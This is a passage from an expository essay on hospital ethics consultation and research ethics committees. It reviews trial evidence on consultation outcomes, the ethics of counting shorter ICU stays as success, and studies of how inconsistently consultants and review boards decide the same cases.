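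Next she gathers the four kinds of information required by the VA's method: the medical facts, the patient's preferences and interests, those of the other people involved, and relevant ethics knowledge such as hospital policy, law and professional codes. She visits the man instead of relying on his chart. The attending is sure of the prognosis, but a neurologist tells her that sedatives may still be affecting the examination and that he would like another week. The man's advance directive names his wife as surrogate but doesn't mention ventilators. His brother remembers him saying, after their father died in intensive care, that he never wanted to end up like that. The wife remembers the same conversation but thought he meant their father's pain. She also mentions that a resident told her on Sunday that her husband was doing better, but the resident was referring to his blood tests.

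When the consultant puts this together, much of the disagreement turns out to be about facts. The wife heard two prognoses and believed the hopeful one, and the attending has been treating an uncertain question as settled. A conflict about values remains, because the wife and the brother understand the man's remark differently. The consultant also works out who has the authority to decide. Here it is the wife, provided she tries to choose what her husband would have chosen, or what is in his interests if nobody can tell.

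The consultant then calls a meeting and goes through the options. The doctors could withdraw the ventilator now if the wife came to think her husband would want that. They could continue treatment with no time limit. Or they could agree on which signs would count as improvement, stop the sedatives, treat him for another week, and meet again. The options do not include removing the ventilator over the wife's objection, because the prognosis is uncertain and the hospital's policy requires further steps before doctors may override a surrogate. The group chooses the extra week.

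The consultant explains this outcome to everyone involved, including the night staff who missed the meeting. She writes it in the man's record, along with the question, the facts, the reasoning and the options, so that the doctor who takes over on Monday doesn't restart the argument.

The last step, support, is following up on the case. She comes back a week later, asks the wife and the staff how the consultation went, and looks for anything likely to cause another dispute. In this unit nobody was responsible for regular family meetings, so relatives heard contradictory news from whoever was on duty. Making someone responsible for them would also help families who never meet an ethics consultant.

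The ventilator keeps running throughout. This favors the wife's position in the meantime, but the doctors can still turn it off later, whereas Dr. Rodriguez's decision to withhold the tube could not be reversed.

Other published methods are shorter. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) describes a Taiwanese trial whose consultants followed five suggestions by Mark Aulisio and co-workers: gather the relevant data, clarify the concepts, clarify the normative issues, help to identify a range of morally acceptable options, and help the parties reach a consensus. These closely match the middle of CASES but leave out restating the request at the start and following up at the end.

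### Helping people decide, or deciding for them

The consultant in the invented case acted as a facilitator. She ruled out one option, left three open, and let the people with authority choose, without saying what she would do. A consultant who issues a verdict would examine the same facts and then tell the wife and the attending what ought to happen.

Facilitation needs limits to be defensible, because a consultant who cared only about agreement could help the wife and the attending settle on something the man had clearly refused. The usual form is therefore facilitation within a range of morally acceptable options. But somebody has to decide where the range ends, and that is a moral judgment too. The consultant partly decided the case when she ruled out overriding the wife, and she would have decided it entirely if she had ruled out two more options.

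Some callers have good reason to want a clear recommendation. Staff in San Diego complained about vague ones, and a doctor whose patient is about to stop breathing can't do much with a list of options. A clear recommendation may also protect the weaker party. A confident attending physician can easily wear down an exhausted relative in a meeting, and a consultant who says plainly that the relative is right gives her view more weight.

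The case against consultants giving verdicts is that they don't have to live with the result and have no special access to the answer. A physician knows more than the family about whether the man will wake up, but a bioethicist doesn't know more than the man's wife about whether a life of barely opening his eyes was worth having to him. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of 48 studies, describes unresolved disagreement over whether a consultant should only facilitate, decide with authority or combine the two.

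Practice varied just as widely in the survey by Fox, Myers and Pearlman, where 65% of services always made recommendations, 29% sometimes did and 6% never did. These figures don't show how many services answered the moral question itself, because a recommendation can be a procedural step, such as holding a family meeting, as well as a decision to withdraw the ventilator.

*Ethics consults the talking cure*, a commentary on consultations in intensive care, describes the consultants mostly as facilitators who helped others communicate, mediated between staff and clarified the issues. It adds that there was no "ethicist ex machina who dropped in and told everyone what was right". According to the commentary, many intensive-care teams don't share information or invite disagreement as well as they should, and an outsider can make them do it. If that is right, a good part of the benefit has little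 to do with ethical expertise.

Moral case deliberation, which is common in the Netherlands, goes further in this direction. *What is a High-Quality Moral Case Deliberation?* describes it as a structured group conversation in which health professionals examine one of their own difficult cases with a trained facilitator. The people treating the patient keep the responsibility, and the discussion reflects their point of view unless the group deliberately brings in the patient's.

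### Four randomized trials

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led two of the four trials. The earlier one, published in 2000, took place at one hospital and enrolled 74 intensive-care patients whose treatment had led to a conflict over values. Among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group spent fewer days in intensive care and on life support. Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups.

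He then ran a larger trial at seven American hospitals, published in *JAMA* in 2003. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes it in detail. Nurses looked for eligible patients on their rounds, so enrollment didn't depend on someone deciding to call the ethics service. Eligible patients were adults whose care had led to a conflict over values or was about to. For example, the team might be split between aggressive treatment and comfort care, relatives might disagree about who should be the surrogate, or a staff member might think the care the family wanted was futile.

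A computer assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to usual care. For each patient in the consultation group, an investigator asked the treating physician for permission. If the physician agreed, a consultant identified the ethical problem, presented options to the parties, offered a follow-up meeting and wrote a note in the chart.

Only 211 of the 278 patients in the intervention group had a consultation. In the usual-care group, 77 of the 273 had one, because any member of the health care team could still ask. Schneiderman and colleagues compared patients by the group the computer had assigned them to, whether or not they had a consultation. This method, called intention-to-treat analysis, keeps the two groups comparable. But it means the trial measured the effect of raising the share of patients with a consultation from 28% to 76%, so if consultations have an effect,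 the result understates it.

Among patients who died in the hospital, those in the consultation group spent an average of 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 for those in usual care. They spent 6.4 days in intensive care compared with 7.9, and 6.5 days on a ventilator compared with 8.2. The difference in days of artificial feeding was not significant. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a three-day difference in intensive care and found about half that. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports no change in outcomes for patients who survived. At least 80% of the people interviewed afterwards, including relatives and staff, called the consultations helpful.

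If consultation shortens conflicts, it might do more good if it began before they started. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested this idea at a large community hospital in San Francisco between 2007 and 2010, with Schneiderman as one of the investigators. They assigned 174 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days to a trained bioethicist, and 210 to usual care. The bioethicist followed each patient until discharge, using a nine-step process to look for open or hidden conflicts. According to *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit*, the process included assessing whether patients could decide for themselves, finding out what they wanted, and helping surrogates with decisions such as whether to resuscitate.

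Adding a bioethicist made no measurable difference. Patients who died had spent 11 days in intensive care in both groups, and 23 days in the hospital with the bioethicist against 21 without. Time on a ventilator, artificial feeding and cost were all about the same, and neither patients nor staff rated the care any better. The trial compared only 108 patients who died, so it could have missed a modest effect, but these figures show no trend toward a benefit. A consultant may help only when there is a dispute, and many of these patients had none, or the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit. The four trials can't show which explanation is right.

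The fourth trial, by Chen and colleagues, again studied open disputes, this time in three surgical intensive-care units at National Taiwan University Hospital from December 2009 to April 2012. Doctors or nurses had requested a consultation for 62 patients, and the investigators assigned 33 to an individual consultant and 29 to usual care, which could still include family meetings and social workers. Attending physicians could overrule the assignment, and as a result two of the 33 had no consultation and four of the 29 had one. The consultants all had doctorates, more than ten years of clinical training and at least 20 hours of ethics courses a year, so they were far better prepared than the typical American consultant.

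The median stay in intensive care was 17 days with a consultation and 30 days without one. The patient's family and the team agreed on the goal of care in 28 of 33 cases (85%) with a consultation, compared with 7 of 29 (24%) without one.

Both results have problems. Staff reported whether there was a consensus, and Chen and colleagues defined it differently in the two groups. In the consultation group, they counted a consensus if anyone followed one of the options the consultant had called acceptable, while in usual care the family and the team had to agree. Patients in the consultation group spent a median of 25 days in the hospital, against 70 in usual care. Counted from the start of the conflict, the medians were 7 and 21 days, so much of the gap must have opened before consultation could have had any effect. With 62 patients, randomization can easily produce groups that differ from the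 start.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths in hospital, consultation vs usual care | Days in intensive care, consultation vs usual care | Whose days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US hospital (2000) | 74 | No significant difference | Fewer with consultation | Patients who died |
| Seven US hospitals (2003) | 551 | 63% vs 58% | 6.4 vs 7.9 | Patients who died |
| San Francisco (2013) | 384 | 32% vs 25% | 11 vs 11 | Patients who died |
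| Taiwan (2014) | 62 | 79% vs 72% | 17 vs 30 | All patients |

In the three trials with figures for each group, more patients died in the consultation group, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Uday Nanavaty, a physician commenting on the seven-hospital trial for Relias Media, says it may have been too small to detect a real difference of five percentage points. He worries that a larger trial could support the suspicion that ethics consultation is a polite way of ending treatment. More deaths wouldn't prove that, since some of those patients may have wanted treatment to stop. Still, these results are a reason not to describe the effect on mortality as zero.

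### What happens when researchers combine the results

A meta-analysis combines several studies into a single estimate. Three of them bear on ethics consultation, and they give very different answers.

Au, Couillard and colleagues (2018), in *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs*, found 16 eligible studies. Pooling results, they estimated that consultation shortens the stay in intensive care by 4.65 days, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 8.86. The odds of reaching a consensus were about four times as high with a consultation, but that interval runs from 1.01 to 16.55, so the data are compatible with almost no effect or a very large one. Of 435 people asked, 383 found consultation helpful, but 113 of 431 surrogates and staff reported stress or disagreed with the recommendations.

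The second estimate is 1.21 fewer days in intensive care, with an interval from 0.16 to 2.25. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) presents this as the effect of ethics consultation and rates the evidence as moderate to high in quality. But the figure comes from a 2017 review by Goldfarb and colleagues of patient- and family-centered care in general, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of ethics consultation.

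The newest analysis, *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers even more kinds of help. It combined 15 randomized trials with 3,678 patients and 2,777 surrogates. The trials tested structured family meetings, printed and online decision aids, and packages that mixed several kinds of support. Only three tested consultations: the seven-hospital trial, the San Francisco trial, and a trial with 20 patients that used a palliative care team.

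Across all patients, shared decision-making had no effect on time in intensive care or in the hospital. It also did not improve surrogates' depression, anxiety or post-traumatic symptoms, or the quality of decisions or communication. The risk of death was 1.05 times that in usual care, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.15. The one significant benefit was that patients who died had spent less time in intensive care. The difference was 0.15 of a standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues think may be too small to matter in practice.

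Even that small benefit may be overstated. Wang and colleagues based it on seven trials that didn't include the San Francisco trial, which measured the same outcome and found 11 days in each group. They used that trial only for mortality. Including it would probably have moved the estimate closer to zero.

These estimates differ mostly because of what the researchers chose to combine. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a review for Cochrane, which sets strict standards for reviews of medical evidence, was more cautious. It pooled only treatment costs, because the studies had reported every other outcome too differently to combine.

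### Whether a shorter stay is a success

The best result in favor of ethics consultation is that patients who died had spent fewer days in intensive treatment. This result has a statistical problem and a moral one.

Randomization makes groups comparable at assignment, but consultation may then affect which patients die, so the patients who died in each group may not be comparable. Suppose that 58 of 100 patients in usual care die, after an average of 12 days. In an identical set of patients with consultations, the same 58 die after the same average of 12 days, and five others, who would have survived, die on the second day because their families agreed to stop treatment. The average among the dead falls from 12 days to 11.2, even though consultation did not shorten treatment for any of the 58 who would have died anyway.

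The numbers in this example resemble those of the seven-hospital trial, where about five more patients per hundred died in the consultation group. That many extra deaths could explain at most about a third of the drop of almost three hospital days, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation unless consultations also changed which patients died without changing the total by much. Comparing all the patients in each group would avoid the problem, and when Wang and colleagues did that across many trials, the difference disappeared.

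The first moral difficulty is the term "nonbeneficial," which the trials defined by outcome. Schneiderman's group applied it to life support for patients who died, and Andereck and colleagues defined it as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. Clinicians cannot use such a definition when deciding on treatment, because it depends on whether the patient survives. Treatment that was reasonable for a patient with a 40% chance of surviving would count as nonbeneficial if he died.

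Even if doctors could tell in advance, counting a shorter stay as a success would assume that treatment without hope of discharge is bad for the patient. Often this is what the family and the team are arguing about. The bus driver's wife may accept that he will die in the hospital and still want him to have ten more days, because his daughter is flying in, or because of their religion. If a trial counts a shorter stay as a success, getting her wish would count as a failure. Nanavaty admits that he has no answer to the mother of a dying young woman who said, "We know she is dying. What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

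In *Ethics consultations can reduce nonbeneficial treatments and costs among dying patients*, Schneiderman explains that consultation can turn care away from "aggressive and futile efforts at prolonging life" and toward a comfortable and dignified death. Intensive care can be painful and frightening, and many people say beforehand that they don't want to die attached to machines. Relatives in his trial were mostly satisfied and did not report feeling coerced. If consultation had simply pressured families to give up, some would probably have said so.

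Relatives' satisfaction is evidence that the consultants behaved well, but it doesn't justify using length of stay to judge the consultations. A shorter stay can mean that a family got its way when it wanted to stop treatment and a surgeon wanted to continue, or that the doctors got theirs. To show who prevailed, a trial would need to report what each side wanted at the start and what happened, not just the average number of days.

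### What researchers could measure instead

Satisfaction is the easiest alternative and has been popular with researchers, but it is no better a guide to quality. Chen and colleagues note that a physician may be pleased because the consultant agreed with him, and a family may be unhappy after an excellent consultation because they wanted a different answer.

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier list by Ellen Fox and co-workers of four things to measure: satisfaction, education, the resolution of conflict, and ethicality, meaning whether the consultation led to more ethical practice. Ethicality matters most, but they found no published instrument for measuring it. Resolution of conflict is easier to count, but it shares a weakness with pure facilitation, which is that everyone can agree on the wrong thing.

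Bell and colleagues sorted the outcomes in their 48 studies into five groups. The most common, in 31 studies, was perceived quality, which includes satisfaction and usefulness. Few studies used a validated tool. Bell and colleagues argue that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's enduring values or averts a harm that patients and clinicians both want to avoid, such as pain. The first criterion could be the basis of a much better trial. Before patients were assigned to groups, an interviewer would record everything known about what each patient wanted. Afterwards, reviewers who did not know which patients had a consultation would judge whether the care matched those wishes. This wouldn't work for patients who had never told anyone what they wanted.

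Au and colleagues propose a list of measures for the process of consultation, because outcomes such as length of stay may not reflect what consultation services were meant to do. *Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation* describes the development of the Euro-MCD, a questionnaire that now covers 26 possible outcomes of such deliberation. It draws on the professionals who take part, so it is better suited to learning whether a discussion helped the staff than whether it helped the patient.

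Fox and her former colleagues at the VA took a third approach and scored the consultant's written record. Their tool rates how well the record states the ethics question, gathers the facts, analyzes them and reaches a conclusion. This fits the CASES steps and lets a reviewer judge the reasoning without deciding which side was right. The risk is that the tool rewards good writing. A consultant could write a careful note about a meeting at which she never let the wife speak. Some consultants also write poor notes or none, and Fox says in Relias Media's *Ethicists have more evidence that consults are effective but outcomes inconsistent* that consultations don't always meet accepted standards for documentation.

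Hospitals could apply any of these methods to their own services, but most don't formally evaluate them. The share of hospitals that did so fell from 28.0% in the 1999–2000 survey to 19.1% in the follow-up, while the number of consultations nationwide nearly doubled. These figures cover formal evaluations whether or not hospitals published them, although Bell and colleagues describe a fall in published accounts of evaluations.

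A hospital that holds one ethics consultation a year couldn't run a trial or learn much from a few satisfaction forms, which excuses some of the hospitals that don't evaluate their consultations. But it could send its written records to experienced reviewers at a larger hospital, who would check whether the consultant had asked the right question and spoken to the family. This would help only if different reviewers gave the same record similar scores.

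## Whether different committees give the same answer

The VA's tool for scoring ethics consultation records sorts them into four levels of quality. *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, in Bioethics Today, reports that reliability was a poor 43% when different raters scored the same record, and that raters are unlikely to agree on a finer scale. If people reading the same document disagree this much about how well a consultant did, consultants may also give different advice about the same patient, and review boards may give different verdicts on the same study. An AI escalation channel with several reviewers would have the same problem if its answers depended on who was on call.

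### Verdicts, reasons and conditions

Two ethics services can give the same advice for different reasons and with different conditions. Suppose two services had advised on the retired bus driver, whose wife and doctors disagreed about his ventilator, and both recommended another week of treatment. The first did so because nobody yet knew whether he would wake up, and the second because the decision belonged to his wife. If the neurologist then became sure that he wouldn't wake up, the first service would change its advice but the second would not. One service might also ask the doctors to stop the sedatives, while the other might ask for a family meeting every two days.

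Verdicts are the easiest of these to count, but the raw count is misleading when panels approve nearly everything, as many do. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) describes a study of Swedish committees that review animal experiments. Between 1989 and 2000 they approved the great majority of applications, 18.1% of them only after changes.

Take 100 proposals and two panels that each approve 80 of them. The panels give the same verdict on 70, which sounds respectable. But two panels that handed out their 80 approvals at random, without reading anything, would be expected to both approve 64 proposals (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4 (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

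kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The full count of the 100 proposals shows the problem.

| | Panel B approves | Panel B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A approves | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Panel A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Panel B approves 15 of the 20 proposals that panel A rejects. If panel A rejects studies because they would endanger people, panel B would have let three-quarters of those studies go ahead.

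Kappa can mislead too. Suppose two panels each approve 98 of 100 proposals and never reject the same one. They agree on 96, slightly fewer than expected by chance, so kappa is just below zero even though the panels differ on only four proposals. With so few rejections, one or two cases can change kappa a lot. It is safer to look at kappa together with the raw count of agreements and how often one panel rejects what the other rejects.

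Neither number shows whether the panels are right, since two panels can agree because they make the same mistake. Researchers measure agreement partly because they have no accepted test of whether an answer is correct. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes et al., 2015) found 198 studies of research ethics review. Sixteen of them discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a measurable definition of either term.

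### Consultants given the same patient

The best-known test of agreement between ethics consultants is a 1993 questionnaire. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) followed it up. The 1993 questionnaire covered 154 people at the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a response rate of 77%. Most respondents sat on ethics committees, and 62% were consultants. They read seven short cases about a patient in a persistent vegetative state and wrote what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment. The cases differed in the patient's advance directive and the family's wishes.

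The respondents broadly agreed on only one of the seven cases, the easiest, in which the directive and the family both asked for treatment to stop. In that case, 93% recommended stopping all treatment. In the other six, recommendations varied considerably. The patient's wishes influenced the recommendations, but no respondent followed the directive every time. Recommendations also depended on the family's wishes, the law, the use of scarce resources, and whether the respondents would want such treatment for themselves.

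The influence of personal preference is the hardest to defend. A consultant's own wish not to be kept alive in that state isn't evidence about what is right for the patient. The variation over family wishes is easier to understand, because reasonable people disagree about how much a grieving family's wishes should count against a document the patient signed years ago. The researchers couldn't judge which recommendations were right, because the published guidelines they examined were generally too equivocal.

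A questionnaire leaves out much of what consultants do. The consultant in the bus driver's case settled much of the dispute by finding that the driver's wife had misunderstood a doctor. Nobody can discover such a thing in a written case. The respondents also answered alone, and a committee might have talked some of them out of an unusual view. But they all had the same facts, so the differences must have come from the respondents. In a real hospital, two consultants would also choose whom to interview and what to ask, which could either increase or reduce the variation.

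There is little later evidence on consultants. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four wanted to establish a consensus, and both ethicists seemed to see themselves as facilitators, but the experts' assessments and recommendations differed. Four people are too few to tell whether nationality, profession or personality explains the differences.

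Evidence of agreement within a single consultation is easier to find than evidence of agreement between committees. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports that all the parties agreed on the advice in 21 of 27 consultations on neurological patients. This shows that the people involved could accept the advice, but another consultant working with another group might have reached a different conclusion.

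*Is there a need for a clear advice?* describes a German service that works as a facilitator, so its consultants may finish without recommending anything. Researchers could still compare facilitators by asking which options each would rule out. In the bus driver's case, one consultant might rule out withdrawing the ventilator against his wife's wishes while another left it open. This difference would be serious for his wife, even though neither consultant had made a recommendation.

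The VA's trouble with scoring consultation records is a further sign that people who do this work disagree. If 43% is the share of records to which two raters gave the same score, and the raters used the four levels equally often, then chance would produce 25% agreement and kappa would be 0.24. Raters who favored one or two levels would agree more often by chance, which would make kappa lower. *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018) describes the VA's response, a short course that taught consultants to match the scores experts had already given to a set of records. Such training can make raters' scores more consistent, but the scores will be only as good as the experts' judgment.

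### One proposal sent to several boards

Researchers can test review boards more cleanly than consultants, because a board mostly judges a written application, which can be copied. Before 2006, most of the British evidence came from investigators who had sent one study to many committees and had usually found the process frustrating. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making* (2006), Angell, Sutton and colleagues instead compared how three committees in one English health region reviewed the same 18 applications. Emma Angell, who administered the committees, chose the applications to cover different types of study and applicant. For each one, a "lead" committee sent the applicant its real decision, while the other two reviewed a dummy copy that was mixed in with their ordinary work and not marked as a dummy.

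All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. On ten of these, the decision was "provisional", meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information before it would approve. Overall, 42 of the 54 decisions were provisional. Angell and colleagues treated the single outright approval as provisional and calculated a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.286. In their data, two committees chosen at random would agree about 76% of the time, compared with 66% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement beyond chance to a good deal of it.

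Six of the applications were rejected by at least one committee. Four of those were rejected by only one committee, and one was rejected by all three. For one application, the committees also disagreed about whether they should be judging the study at all. One rejected it, one declared it outside its remit, and one asked for changes. The applicant heard only from the lead committee and could not have known that another committee might have answered differently.

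"Provisional" can also hide a lot of disagreement, because two committees that both ask for changes may want opposite ones. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) show this in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, for which they sent the same application to 12 British committees. The trial would compare two existing ways of treating premature babies during blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds for about 12 hours because they worry that feeding raises the risk of a serious gut disease, while others think stopping is more dangerous. Since both practices were routine, the researchers wanted to enroll every eligible baby unless the parents opted out after receiving an explanation.

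The Health Research Authority, which runs England's committees, asked 88 of them to take part in a comparison, and 27 agreed. Members knew a test application might arrive but not which one it was. Four committee coordinators noticed that the same application had gone to several committees, and the Authority asked them to keep this secret. The researchers gave standardized answers to questions and defended opt-out consent wherever a committee challenged it.

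Nine committees approved the trial, and three refused because of the consent process. One called it "recruitment without consent" and refused without asking for a reply. Another thought the researchers should ask parents for consent because they had the opportunity. The third accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies, but not in this one, and gave no further explanation.

The nine approvals also differed. Four of the committees raised no concern about the consent process. One wanted a full note of the consent discussion in the baby's paper records. Others asked for a card explaining the process to parents, an opt-out form for parents to keep, or a formal record that the parents had decided not to opt out. The ninth first wrote that opting out did "not seem to be ethical" but accepted it after the researchers sent more evidence. One committee wanted the two-page information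 sheet rewritten to cover everything in the national guidance, while another found it too long and complex.

The ninth committee changed its mind after learning more through the correspondence, so its objection came at least partly from missing information. Two of the committees that refused also received replies but still thought the consent process was wrong. Gale and colleagues find the majority reassuring and worry that the three that refused gave too little weight to the parents who had helped design the trial. But Gale and colleagues wanted to use opt-out consent, and a nine-to-three majority doesn't settle whether parents should have to say yes. The experiment may also understate the variation, because 61 committees declined to take part and the volunteers may have been more confident in their decisions.

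The Authority also runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debates, in which about 20 committees discuss an application that has already been through the system. The committees know it is an exercise and can't question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analyzed the minutes of two of these exercises.

In one exercise, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavorable one, and it was not clear from the minutes why some had chosen one over the other. In the other exercise, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavorable one, either because of safety concerns or because the study would include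 vulnerable young mothers. Some of the other committees thought the research needed to include these mothers.

Trace and Kolstoe also measured how far committees agreed on what mattered in an application. They sorted the comments in the minutes into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if about half or more of the committees had raised it. A committee's score is the share of its themes that were top themes. The committees reviewing the herbal medicine trial raised 130 themes between them, of which only eight were top themes, and their average score was 0.23. The average was 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the neonatal trial, whose minutes Gale and colleagues had published. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

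These scores confirm that committees spend much of their time on points that most other committees don't raise, but they are a poor measure of a committee's quality. A committee that raised only one common point would score a perfect 1, while a committee that noticed a real danger everyone else had missed would score lower for it. Trace and Kolstoe also did not distinguish favorable from unfavorable comments, so two committees could count as agreeing about a theme even if one saw a strength and the other a flaw. Some of the themes were trivial. Twelve of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or the title of the information sheet for the sleep box study, which made this a top theme.

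Committees that review animal experiments may be the least consistent. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had 150 real American protocols reviewed again by another committee. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated, and in most cases the second committee approved what the first had disapproved. A journal comment on the study adds that the second reviews tended to be harsher, but that this did not fully account for the disagreement. Reviewers judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. This may explain some of the disagreement, because reviewers have to guess when they can't tell what an investigator plans to do.

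Varga reports that the committees in that study disagreed significantly on every aspect they rated except the pain the animals were likely to feel, which was also the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. In an earlier American study, 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. They generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified. Detailed criteria probably help committees agree, though pain may also be easier to assess than whether an experiment is worth doing.

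The table shows how often two randomly chosen committees from each human-research experiment would have given the same verdict, calculated from the published decisions.

| Experiment | Committees | Verdicts | Pairs of committees with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, 18 applications | 3 | Unanimous on 11 | 76% |
| Gale and colleagues, neonatal trial | 12 | 9 approved, 3 refused | 59% |
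| Shared Ethical Debate, herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 49% |
| Shared Ethical Debate, sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 61% |

The three lower figures probably exaggerate how much committees disagree in their ordinary work. Each comes from a single study, and at least the herbal medicine trial and the neonatal trial raised contentious questions. A single study also can't provide a useful kappa, because we can't tell whether the application was difficult or the committees disagree about most things. In the two Shared Ethical Debates, the committees also couldn't talk to the researchers, who might have satisfied some of the committees that gave an unfavorable opinion.

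### Local precedents

Committees may differ from each other while each stays consistent with its own past decisions. The sociologist Laura Stark, who observed American review boards at work, calls such decisions "local precedents" in her 2012 book *Behind Closed Doors*. When a study resembles one the board has already reviewed, members remember how they handled the earlier one and treat the new one the same way.

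Suppose two boards at different universities each review their first study that pays people with a drug addiction to take part. On one board, a member who runs a clinic argues that participants would spend cash on drugs, and the board requires vouchers. On the other, a member argues that vouchers are demeaning, and the board allows cash. Fifteen years later, both boards still follow these decisions, though the two members have left and few people remember the arguments. Each board treats like cases alike, and researchers at each university know what to expect. But the two boards would give different answers to the same application because of who happened to be in the room when the question first came up.

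Some evidence fits this account. Varga describes interviews with members of Swedish animal ethics committees, who considered their committee's traditions important to its decisions. One committee in the neonatal experiment wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept that the Committee recognises", which suggests its members were comparing the application with their own past practice. The statement may also have been a considered objection, and one letter is not enough to tell.

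Nobody seems to have measured whether boards are consistent with themselves over time. The obvious test is to give a board an application it decided some years earlier, with the details changed enough that members would not recognize it. Nicholls and colleagues found only two studies that collected data over time. One followed what became of the projects a committee had approved, and the other counted the projects submitted to a committee and the changes it required. For now, the evidence that boards are self-consistent comes from observers' accounts of meetings.

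If local precedents cause much of the variation, sharing them should reduce it. The Health Research Authority has proposed a formal way to record and share past decisions, and Gale and colleagues want a searchable collection. The two boards in the invented example could then see each other's arguments about cash and vouchers. But a shared collection would also spread mistakes, because if other boards copied a bad first decision, their decisions would become more consistent but worse.

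### Whether variation is a fault

Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin defended some of this variation in a 2004 article in *Bioethics*. As Angell and colleagues summarize the distinction, committees may differ because they make different moral judgments, which may be unavoidable, acceptable or even desirable. They may also differ because of irrationality, carelessness or conflicts of interest, which should be reduced or removed.

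One reason to tolerate differences in moral judgment is the lack of an agreed answer. In the neonatal trial, each committee had to weigh a parent's right to consent before their baby is enrolled against the value of including the sickest babies, whose parents may be less likely to sign a form. Two careful committees can weigh these differently without either making an error. Requiring them to agree would impose one committee's view on the other, and that view might be wrong. Variation also keeps a question open, since nobody would have seen how opt-out consent worked in practice if every committee had refused it.

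Another argument is that research participants are owed a careful review by competent and independent people. On this view, a participant whose study had such a review has received what she was owed, even if another committee would have decided differently. Most people accept something similar about juries.

The reply is that like cases deserve like treatment. Suppose two hospitals plan identical trials, but their committees disagree about opt-out consent. One hospital enrolls babies only if their parents agree, while the other enrolls them unless their parents object. The babies face the same risks and the parents have the same interest in deciding, so the difference in treatment needs a justification. The fact that a different committee reviewed the trial doesn't explain why some parents should have less protection. Trace and Kolstoe raise this worry about unequal treatment, and add that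 researchers complain when similar studies get different answers.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't show which answer everyone should get. Two committees could satisfy it by both giving the parents too little protection. It is also weaker when the cases aren't really alike. For example, a committee whose hospital's patients mostly speak another language has a good reason to ask for a different information sheet.

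Each argument applies to some kinds of variation better than others. The defense of moral judgment applies to the disputes about opt-out consent and about including vulnerable young mothers in the sleep box study, because in both the committees had roughly the same facts and weighed them differently. It also applies to consultants at the bedside who disagree about how much a family's wishes should count against an old advance directive.

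This defense doesn't cover disagreement about what a rule requires. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees interpreted the word "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently, so they disagreed about whether the law applied to the samples. The researchers needed one answer. The defense doesn't cover oversights either. Five of the 15 committees wanted evidence that the medicines regulator had approved the herbs, so either ten committees missed something necessary or five asked for something unnecessary. The defense also doesn't cover the consultants whose advice depended on what they would want for themselves.

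Trace and Kolstoe describe a proposal to make committees more consistent by having them apply published codes and leave broader moral questions alone. They agree that this consistency is easier to achieve, but they argue that new research keeps raising problems that the codes do not cover. The neonatal trial supports their argument, because its committees had national guidance on information sheets and still disagreed about consent. Gale and colleagues concluded that the committees needed more guidance on consent.

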